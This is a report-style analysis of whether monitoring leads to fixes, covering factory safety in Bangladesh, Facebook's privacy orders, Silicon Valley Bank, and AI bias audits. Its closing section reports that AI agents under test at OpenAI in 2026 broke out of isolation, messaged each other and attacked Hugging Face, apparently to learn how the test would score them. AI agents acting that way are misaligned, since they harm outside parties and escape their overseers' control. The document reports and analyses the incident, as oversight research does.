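A high correction rate does not show that factories break the rules less often afterwards. Follow-up inspections produced 60,413, or 39 percent, of the findings in the June report. The total rose by 871 in the three months from March. Some of these hazards may be old faults that the first inspector missed, or new ones created by a new machine or an extra floor. Others may be faults that the factory fixed and then allowed to return. The report does not separate these groups, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of repeat violations.

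How long a correction lasts depends on the fault. A column that engineers have strengthened will stay strong for years, whatever the manager does, but an escape route that is clear on the day of the inspection can be full of boxes a week later. So "corrected" comes close to meaning "safer from now on" for structural faults, while for escape routes it may describe only the day of the visit.

Frequent visits can deal with part of this problem. The International Accord counts 76,804 inspections, or more than 40 for each factory now in the programme, although some took place at factories that have since left. Workers can also report hazards between visits through a complaints system, which the International Accord planned to expand from mid-November 2025, according to its *Report of the Accord pilot safety assessments in Pakistan*. Visits and complaints make detection more likely, and a published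 plan makes it more likely that action will follow.

The progress reports also don't count injuries or deaths. On 20 September 2026 there was a gas cylinder explosion and fire at Pretty Composite Textiles in Ashulia, near Dhaka. Neither one accident nor a year without one can show whether the programme works, because disasters on the scale of Rana Plaza are rare. A fair test would compare accidents at covered factories with accidents at similar factories outside the programme, before and after 2013. It would also track wages and jobs, since a factory that has to pay for a new staircase may cut them to cover the expense.

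There is still good reason to think the repairs made workers safer, because the danger from a weak column or a missing fire exit is well understood, and correcting the fault removes it. But this reasoning applies only to the faults that engineers found, and is little evidence of whether managers became more careful in general.

### Who paid, and who was left out

Brands had to make money available for repairs, but they could meet this duty with loans that the factories had to repay. One supplier quoted in the International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh* had been unable to afford a fire detection system. The supplier says the Accord covered 75 percent of the cost and arranged an interest-free loan from a buyer for the rest. The Accord chose this story for its own website, so other suppliers may have had much less help.

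Suppliers can fairly object that brands demanded safer buildings without promising to pay more for each shirt. This also affects safety, because factories that have to pay for repairs themselves are likely to take longest over the expensive ones. The low rates for alarms and sprinklers are consistent with this, but technical difficulty and slow verification could also explain them.

The programme covers only factories that signatory brands list as suppliers. A factory that sells to other buyers has no duty under the agreement, even if its building is just as weak. A supplier facing a large repair bill can try to switch to those buyers, which could move the danger out of the programme without reducing it. By September 2026, 248 brands had signed the agreement and it covered 2.8 million workers, so switching meant giving up a large part of the market. A similar accord operates in Pakistan,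 and its parties agreed in February 2026 to renew it.

### Public attention after the disaster

Some factories might have made repairs without the Accord. After Rana Plaza, journalists, customers and governments were all watching Bangladesh, and owners had just seen a weak building collapse. That attention also led to the Accord, so a simple comparison of factories before and after 2013 can't separate the Accord's effect from that of the attention.

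Events before the collapse suggest that attention alone was not enough to make most brands commit to a safety agreement. In December 2010 a fire at a factory that supplied several large American brands killed 29 workers. Brands met unions the following April to discuss an agreement, but Doorey reports that most lost interest as attention to the fire faded. By late 2012 only two companies had signed, and the agreement needed at least four more to take effect. No others joined after a fire killed 112 workers that November.

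These disasters attracted less attention than Rana Plaza, so they don't show what would have happened after 2013 without a contract. But brands dropped the subject within months when they were free to do so. The Accord still bound its signatories after news coverage had faded, when the expensive repairs were only beginning.

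## Facebook and Silicon Valley Bank under supervision

Monitoring can fail if faults go unreported or if they are not fixed in time. Under the Accord, engineers had to find a weak column, and the factory then had to strengthen it before it gave way. At Facebook, outside assessors checked the privacy programme every two years but did not report the fault that led to a $5 billion penalty. Government examiners repeatedly reported faults at Silicon Valley Bank, but 31 of their findings were still open when the bank collapsed in March 2023.

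Facebook and Silicon Valley Bank are single cases, so neither can be used to estimate how much monitoring reduces violations. Nobody knows how Facebook would have behaved without assessors, or how the bank would have behaved with stricter examiners. The bank's case also concerns uncorrected weaknesses more than misconduct. Its managers may have broken some rules, but it failed mainly because they took bad risks.

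### Facebook's first privacy order

In December 2009 Facebook changed its website so that information its users had kept private, such as their lists of friends, became public. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2011), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Facebook did not warn users or ask for their approval. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had not disclosed that outside apps could see nearly all of a user's personal data.

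When some members of the public asked the FTC to fine Facebook, it replied that the law gave it no power to seek a fine for the alleged violations (FTC, 2012). But Facebook would face civil penalties if it broke the order that settled the case. eWeek's *Facebook, FTC Settlement on User-Privacy Issues Approved* gives the maximum as $16,000 per violation, which could add up to a very large sum for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

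The order became final in August 2012. It required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing their information beyond their privacy settings (FTC, 2012), and to run a "comprehensive privacy program". According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011), Facebook had to test this programme and adjust it based on the results. An independent professional also had to assess it within 180 days, and then every other year for 20 years.

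Facebook's supervision formally went beyond monitoring, because the company had a standing duty to adjust its programme to correct weaknesses and could face a penalty if it did not. But that duty had little effect unless someone recorded a weakness.

### What the assessors reported

Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as its assessor. The first assessment covered the six months to February 2013. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook said PwC had concluded that the programme was operating effectively throughout that period, and described PwC's examination as exhaustive. The privacy group EPIC (2013) obtained the letter through a freedom of information request.

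PwC tested Facebook's controls against a description of the programme that Facebook's own management had written. An assessment of this kind can confirm that a company does what its managers claim, but it is much less likely to reveal a risk that the description leaves out. For example, if the programme as described requires every app developer to accept Facebook's rules on data, an assessor can confirm that every developer clicked "accept" without learning whether any of them followed the rules.

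A personality quiz on Facebook collected data about the people who took it and their friends, as many as 87 million people by Facebook's later estimate. The quiz's developer passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. A newspaper reported this in December 2015, and it became an international scandal in March 2018. PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017, a period that included the first newspaper report, and again concluded that they were working effectively.

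The deterrence formula assumes that an inspection always finds the fault. To drop that assumption, we can add d, the chance that an inspection reports a fault that exists. The expected cost of leaving the fault is then

p × d × (s × F + R)

Facebook was certain to have an assessment, so p was 1. If a reported fault would certainly bring a $5 billion fine, but the assessor had only a one percent chance of reporting it, the expected cost of leaving the fault would be $50 million, ignoring publicity. That is a small sum for a company of Facebook's size. The formula understates the risk, though, because journalists can also find faults, as they did here.

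A company that hires its own assessor creates a conflict of interest, as in Gujarat before the audit trial changed who paid the auditors. Many of Gujarat's auditors reported false readings, but I know of no evidence that PwC did. Facebook's case may be closer to the audits at Rana Plaza, where an auditor could do what the client had asked and still miss the fault that mattered. Evaluators who work inside AI companies could face the same problem if the companies decide what the evaluators examine.

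### The 2019 settlement

In July 2019 the US government sued Facebook for breaking the 2012 order. According to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), the complaint alleged that Facebook had misled users about how far they could control their data and what outside parties could see, and had failed to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to address the risks. It also alleged that Facebook had misrepresented how it would use phone numbers that people gave for account security.

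The first two allegations closely resemble those behind the 2012 order. If they are true, Facebook committed repeat violations while under a binding order and regular outside assessment. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to pay $5 billion. In April 2020 the FTC replaced the old order with a much longer one, over the dissent of two commissioners.

Under the new order, an assessor may not rest any finding mainly on management's assertions. Each assessment must identify gaps and weaknesses in the programme, list the evidence behind its conclusions, such as documents, samples and interviews, and explain why that evidence is sufficient. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor.

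Facebook still selects the assessor, but the FTC and a committee of independent directors must approve the choice. The assessor meets this committee every quarter, partly without managers in the room. Facebook can't remove the assessor unless a majority of the committee agrees.

The order is less strict about what happens after a finding. Management must present the committee with plans to fix problems found in an assessment, but that provision sets no deadline for the work. The order is stricter about misuse of data by outside parties. If Facebook confirms a case that affects at least 500 users, it must report it to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days, then send an update every 30 days until it has finished investigating and correcting the problem.

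Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, must also certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order. According to the FTC (2019), a false certification exposes him to civil and criminal penalties. This personal liability partly addresses the problem that managers make the decisions but the company pays the fine.

In May 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found substantial gaps and weaknesses in the programme, and it proposed further restrictions on the company, by then renamed Meta. This suggests the stricter rules made faults more visible, though the FTC was citing the assessor to support its own proposal, and any assessor might have looked harder after the scandal.

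### The order in 2025 and 2026

The 2020 order remained in place through 2025 and 2026 and requires assessments until 2040. But Meta disputes the FTC's authority over the settlement. In November 2026 its lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that the judge's court has exclusive jurisdiction over it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). A duty to fix faults is weaker while the parties dispute who can enforce it.

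American states have pursued Meta separately. A New Mexico jury found that it had wilfully lied 26 times, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The lies concerned data privacy and other subjects, including an outside investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A judge then ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

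In August 2026 a federal court approved a settlement between Meta and 29 states, mostly about harm to children. It includes about $459 million for state claims over Cambridge Analytica, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026). Meta and a committee of the states will together choose an auditor for the child-safety measures. The auditor will publish summaries of its reports and review Meta's plans for correcting any material gaps.

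### What a bank must do after a finding

Government examiners, rather than an assessor hired by the bank, read a bank's confidential records, meet its managers throughout the year and issue formal findings. The Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) issues two kinds of finding. A *matter requiring attention* obliges the bank to correct a weakness, and a *matter requiring immediate attention* obliges it to do so as a priority. Examiners then judge whether the correction is good enough. If the bank doesn't correct the weakness, examiners can use the written findings to help build a case for enforcement.

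In principle, every formal finding comes with a required fix. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings about its safety and soundness when it failed, triple the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023).

The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure lists the dates and subjects of the 31 findings. Twelve required immediate attention, and one of those had been open since June 2020. By my count, 15 of the 31 concerned information technology, data and outside suppliers, six concerned liquidity (the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back), and only one concerned losses from changes in interest rates.

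Silicon Valley Bank failed because of liquidity and interest rate problems. It held large deposits from technology companies and their investors, mostly above the deposit insurance limit, and had put much of the money into long-term bonds. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. In 2022 interest rates rose, the bonds lost value, and customers began withdrawing their deposits.

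On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it was selling securities and intended to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to take another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

### Sixteen months of escalation

The first formal findings about liquidity that were still open at the failure came 16 months before it.

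| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Supervisors rate the bank's management satisfactory |
| November 2021 | A new team issues six findings on liquidity and considers a downgrade, but decides it needs more evidence |
| May 2022 | The team issues three findings for immediate attention, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade the bank and plan an enforcement agreement |
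| October 2022 | The bank changes assumptions in its liquidity stress test |
| November 2022 | Supervisors issue a finding on interest rate risk |
| March 2023 | The bank fails while the agreement is still a draft |

The planned agreement was a *memorandum of understanding*, an informal enforcement action. The August downgrade created a presumption that supervisors would take such an action, but nearly seven months later several offices at the Fed and the California regulator were still working on the text. They had also delayed the agreement to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything.

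In 2021 supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank to expect a memorandum about its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. That gave the bank good reason to take the next warning less seriously.

Staff told the Fed's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required this. The new team also hesitated to overturn a satisfactory rating that its predecessors had given only months earlier, and the bank's profits still looked strong. From 2017 to 2019, examiners spent fewer hours on the bank each year while it grew rapidly.

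The review is a self-assessment, which affects how much weight its explanations deserve. Michael Barr, who led it, became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in July 2022, so the policies it criticises were mostly his predecessor's. But the review also criticises what supervisors did after he arrived, and acknowledges that the effect of the policy changes on this bank is difficult to judge. In his cover letter (Federal Reserve, 2023), Barr first blamed the bank's managers, calling the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement".

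The contrast with Facebook is imperfect because examiners also failed to report some of Silicon Valley Bank's faults. They saw in 2020, 2021 and 2022 that the bank was exceeding its own limits on interest rate risk, but according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, they issued no formal finding on the subject until November 2022. Until then, the bank had no binding duty to correct the weakness that would damage it most.

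### How the bank responded to the findings

From 2019, the Fed issued 54 findings to Silicon Valley Bank, which corrected some of them. After criticism of its risk management, the bank replaced its chief risk officer and hired staff with experience at large banks.

Examiners had criticised Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity *stress test*, a model of how much cash it would need if depositors withdrew their money quickly. The bank then built a better one. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the new test showed that the bank would have been about $18 billion short over 30 days on the August 2022 figures, and about $23 billion short over 90 days on the September figures.

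Management then borrowed more and looked for other sources of funds, but in October it also changed the assumptions in the test. Two of the changes lowered the cash the bank appeared to need over 30 days by roughly $8 billion and $5 billion. The bank had done something similar in April, when it adopted a poorly supported assumption that deposits would stay longer, which made its interest rate risk look smaller.

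The original finding led to a better test. But examiners had cited a bad measurement, so correcting it did not oblige the bank to hold more cash. Supervisors knew about the October changes and planned to examine them in 2023. According to the review, once the test showed a shortfall, supervisors should have ordered the bank to raise cash immediately.

### Would faster action have saved the bank?

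In its review, the Fed accepts that stricter requirements may not have prevented Silicon Valley Bank's failure, although it thinks they would have made the bank more resilient. It also accepts that emergency funding may not have stopped such a fast run. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* criticises the review for blaming looser regulation rather than inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases.

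In November 2021, before interest rates rose, Silicon Valley Bank could have reduced its holdings of long-term bonds at little cost. By late 2022 the bonds had lost much of their value, and selling them meant recognising the loss. When the bank did announce a sale, depositors ran the next day. An order to fix the problem in late 2022 might have set off the same run a few months earlier.

Other corrections would have cost the bank little even then. It had not tested whether it could borrow from the Fed's emergency lending facility, and it could not move its bonds there quickly when it needed to. In November 2021, examiners had reported weaknesses in its emergency funding plans. Better preparation might only have slowed the collapse, but even a few days' delay could have given the authorities more options.

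One possible remedy is to make escalation automatic. US regulators must already act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but by then it is often too late. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that regulators consider triggers based on other warning signs. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that they considered the idea but did not adopt it. Automatic triggers would leave less room for delay, though a badly chosen one could force a healthy bank into expensive changes.

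### Fewer findings that require a fix

Since 2025, US regulators have moved towards making fewer formal findings. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed a stricter test for issuing them. The final rule, issued in August 2026, applies from 2 November.

Under the rule, examiners may issue a matter requiring attention only for a violation of banking law, or for an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. They can still report lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", but the bank doesn't have to correct these, or even show them to its board, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026). So the two agencies now only monitor these lesser weaknesses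 and no longer require banks to fix them.

The OCC has also made it easier for a bank to get out of an enforcement order. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency For Supervisory And Enforcement* (2026) explains that the agency may now end an order after "substantial compliance". The Fed, which is not part of the joint rule, published its own principles for supervisors in October 2025. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr, wants examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. In *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation*, she argues that subjective or tangential issues can distract them from the risks that threaten a bank's survival.

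Silicon Valley Bank offers some support for her view. Half of its open findings were about technology, data and suppliers, while examiners put off a full review of interest rate risk until 2023. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) similarly argued that examiners had plenty of powers but needed to direct them at the core risks to a bank's finances. Bowman has since commissioned another review of the failure, and said in September 2026 that its early results supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

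But the same history is also an argument against the changes. If the 2023 review is right, supervisors acted late partly because they thought they needed more proof. The new rule raises the standard of proof further, and it defines financial harm by capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, leaving out the quality of management. At Silicon Valley Bank, poor management was visible well before the losses. Under the new standard, an examiner would have to explain how a weak board could cause material financial harm at a bank that was reporting healthy profits.

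The liquidity findings of November 2021 would probably have met the new standard, because the rule covers harm that has not happened yet. The findings about the board and internal audit are less certain to have met it. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, reports that the rule leaves banks with more responsibility for managing nonmaterial risks themselves. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* describes cuts that have reduced the number of experienced examiners, so the agencies may also be less able to notice when a bank manages these risks badly.

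The rule makes it possible to study monitoring without a required fix, because the same examiners will now report some weaknesses that a bank must correct and others that it may ignore. Observations will cover milder problems than formal findings, but the agencies could compare weaknesses that barely met the standard for a formal finding with those that barely missed it. A few years later, they could check how many of each the banks had corrected. Examination records are confidential, so outside researchers would need the agencies' help to do this.

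## Published bias audits of AI products

Two US bank regulators now let banks leave some reported weaknesses uncorrected, and companies whose AI products fail a bias audit have often had the same freedom. In 2018 two researchers published the error rates of face-analysis software from three named companies, which had no duty to improve it. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of their hiring software, but not to act on the results. In both cases a poor score did not in itself break a law, so this section covers whether reported faults persisted, not only whether anyone committed a repeat violation.

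### Testing face analysis on parliamentarians

In 2017 several companies sold software that developers could build into their apps to classify the person in a photograph as male or female. The usual test photographs could hide a serious fault because most of the people in them had light skin. In one US government set, 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women, so misclassifying 35 percent of these women would add only about 1.5 percentage points to a product's overall error rate.

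For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) compiled a more balanced set of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Official portraits should have been easy to classify. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. About 270 of the people were darker-skinned women.

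In April and May 2017 the researchers tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. All three made by far the most errors on darker-skinned women, and none misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Poor photographs don't seem to explain the gap. The South African portraits showed people of many skin tones in consistent lighting and poses, and Microsoft's product misclassified only darker-skinned women in them.

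The researchers then followed a procedure from computer security, where someone who discovers a flaw tells the maker before telling the public. In December 2017, they sent the companies a version of the paper without company names. The New York Times reported the results, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

### The second test

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products on the same photographs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested products that the first audit had not covered, from Amazon and from Kairos, a small face-recognition company.

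| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

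Microsoft's product misclassified about 56 of the 270 darker-skinned women in 2017 and about four in 2018. IBM's product still misclassified one in six in 2018. These figures don't show how well face analysis works now.

IBM released its new version first, after 66 days, while Microsoft and Face++ took a little over six months. IBM's updated results were ready when Buolamwini presented the study in February 2018, so IBM must have done much of the work before the press coverage. IBM may have been trying to limit the bad publicity it expected, or it may not have known about the fault until the researchers reported it.

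IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent on darker-skinned women, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident. The independent retest counted every answer and put the rate at 17 percent.

### How much the audit explains

IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, which is direct evidence that it influenced at least these two companies. But they might have released better software in 2018 anyway, because accuracy may have been rising across the industry. The large improvement for darker-skinned women doesn't rule this out, since the error rate for lighter-skinned men was already close to zero and could hardly fall further.

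The scores of Amazon and Kairos are better evidence against a general trend. IBM improved the least of the three companies in the first audit, but its error rate on darker-skinned women still halved. If Amazon's rate had also halved by August 2018, its product would have misclassified more than 60 percent of these women in 2017, which is worse than guessing. Amazon therefore probably improved more slowly than those three companies, though nobody had tested its product in 2017.

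Showing that the audit caused the difference is harder. With three companies in one group and two in the other, one company's budget or release schedule could explain it. The researchers also didn't choose the companies at random. They added Amazon because police used its software, and Kairos because it had publicly responded to the first audit. Kairos had therefore been under some of the same pressure, so it is a poor example of a company the audit didn't affect. Chance variation is a less likely explanation for the improvement, because the researchers chose the first three companies for reasons such as market share, not for bad scores.

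The companies also knew what the test involved. Raji and Buolamwini state that nobody had shared the photographs with the companies or the public before the second test, although a footnote in the original paper offers them for download. Either way, the paper described the test in enough detail for IBM to build a copy. The test used official portraits of politicians, and a product adjusted to do well on those might do worse on snapshots.

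Improvement on one task may not carry over to another. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of them on whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. IBM also created a new problem in trying to fix the original fault, because it assembled a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs without the uploaders' agreement.

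Buolamwini worked on both studies, so the second is partly an evaluation of her own audit. Gebru worked for Microsoft's research division when the first appeared. But the error rates are fairly simple counts, and the improvements are too large to come from small choices in the analysis. I think the audit probably made the three companies fix this fault sooner. There is much less sign of general deterrence. Amazon and Kairos had six months after the press coverage to prepare for a test of their own, and both still did badly on darker-skinned women.

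### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

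The main measure is the *impact ratio*. Suppose a tool passes 50 of every 100 men who apply and 35 of every 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish this ratio, but not to change the tool or stop using it. The city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

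Local Law 144 sets penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but only for failing to audit, publish or give notice. Other laws forbid discrimination, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. One violation of Local Law 144 can cost at most $547,500 a year, and only if the city notices, while a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a bad result may therefore risk less money by hiding the audit.

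Employers can also decide that the law doesn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human reviewers. If two employers buy the same software, one may have to publish an audit while the other doesn't, because the second says its recruiters give the score less weight, a claim outsiders can't easily check.

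An honest audit can still miss a fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They also let auditors combine data from many jobs and employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool passes 60 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 60 women for the second. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the combined data shows 90 men and 90 women passing, a ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing the combined figure from the figures for each job.

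### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for published bias audits in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked employers whether the students had missed anything.

The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, but only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire graduates of Cornell University, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

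The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, while others may have been waiting for an auditor or sending notices only to people who applied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether the employer has violated the law.

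The published results looked remarkably good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in the sample had published a report with two low ratios and taken it down before the students began their search. Together, this is fairly strong evidence that employers published mainly the good results.

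Reports also left out about a fifth of the ratios because too few people from a group had applied. City rules allow this when a group makes up less than 2 percent of the data, since ratios based on so few people are unreliable. But most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups, so a tool could disadvantage them for years without any published figure showing it.

Publication was still uncommon in the second year. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024.

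### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. An applicant can complain only if they know that software was used to assess their application, that the law covers the software and that the employer should have published an audit. When Wright and colleagues wrote their study, they knew of no complaints.

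In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

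If all 17 were real faults, the department had caught about one in 17 of those in documents that employers had posted on their own websites. The department didn't use its workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

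### Changes in 2026

The department has a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has given the department more money and staff, and that the department now has a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In the autumn of 2026, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

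Better enforcement could make more employers publish their audits, but wouldn't oblige them to fix a biased tool. Pressure to fix it is more likely to come from discrimination law, where the federal government and New York State have moved in opposite directions. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effect without proof of intent. In December 2025 New York State wrote liability for such effects into its human rights law, though its courts had mostly accepted these claims already.

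The state amendment gives employers a stronger reason both to fix a tool with a ratio of 0.7 and not to publish the ratio. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains.

### Why publicity worked better for face analysis

The face-analysis companies could not stop the researchers from publishing. In New York, the employer commissions the audit and decides whether anyone sees it. A company can avoid the loss from bad publicity (R in the deterrence formula) by withholding the audit if nobody is likely to punish it for doing so.

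The face-analysis scores were also easy to compare because the three products had classified the same faces in the same months. A developer who disliked IBM's result could switch to Microsoft's product. A New York impact ratio depends on who applied to a particular employer as well as on the software, so a ratio of 0.85 at one bank and 0.95 at another does not show which bank has the better tool. The city keeps no central collection of the reports. An applicant who finds one still cannot tell from it how biased the human recruiters are, and may need the job too much to apply elsewhere.

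Microsoft, IBM and Face++ controlled the software that had done badly. IBM and Microsoft suggested that more varied training photographs had helped, and they could check each answer against a known label. Most employers in New York rent their hiring tools and can't retrain them. The vendor usually can, but it has no duties under the law. Correct answers are also harder to define in hiring, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

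The public was also paying attention to face analysis. Civil rights groups and members of Congress cited the 2018 results in letters about police use of face recognition. In June 2020 IBM left the market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. These decisions came during mass protests over racial justice, which probably mattered more than the audit, but campaigners could already cite figures for named companies. OSHA's press releases had a similar limit, since they improved safety at nearby workplaces only where unions were strong enough to use the news.

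New York's experience is a poor test of whether publicity makes companies fix biased hiring tools, because so little became public. The law may have had some effect inside companies. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. The researchers think the law is most likely to work by making employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them. It is unclear whether applicants benefit when an employer goes back to human judgement, because nobody audits those decisions.

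Wright and colleagues suggest that the law should cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight an employer claims to give it, and that all reports should go to one public collection. They also suggest a minimum acceptable impact ratio, which would bring the law much closer to requiring a fix. If the city set that minimum before it stopped employers from deciding for themselves whether the law applied, those with the worst tools would have even more reason to decide that it did not.

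## Outside testing of frontier AI developers in 2026

An employer in New York can avoid a bias audit by deciding that the city's law doesn't cover its software. *Frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have had even more freedom. For most of 2026 they chose who tested their models, often approved what the testers published, and decided what to do about the results. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. By the end of November, California had sued OpenAI, and both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

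An *agent* is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, using software tools and sometimes the internet. Developers test how well their agents can hack to learn how dangerous a model could be. These tests usually take place in simulated networks, sometimes with the normal safeguards turned down. In the incidents of 2026, agents under test or in training reached real systems without authorisation.

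### Agents that reached real systems

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI's technical report of August dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

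Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from another nonprofit then investigated. METR's report of 26 August describes about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would score them.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had only two days on site at first and six in total. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

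OpenAI chose to tighten its controls on agents, build more isolated test environments and spend more on catching misbehaviour early, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. It also paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

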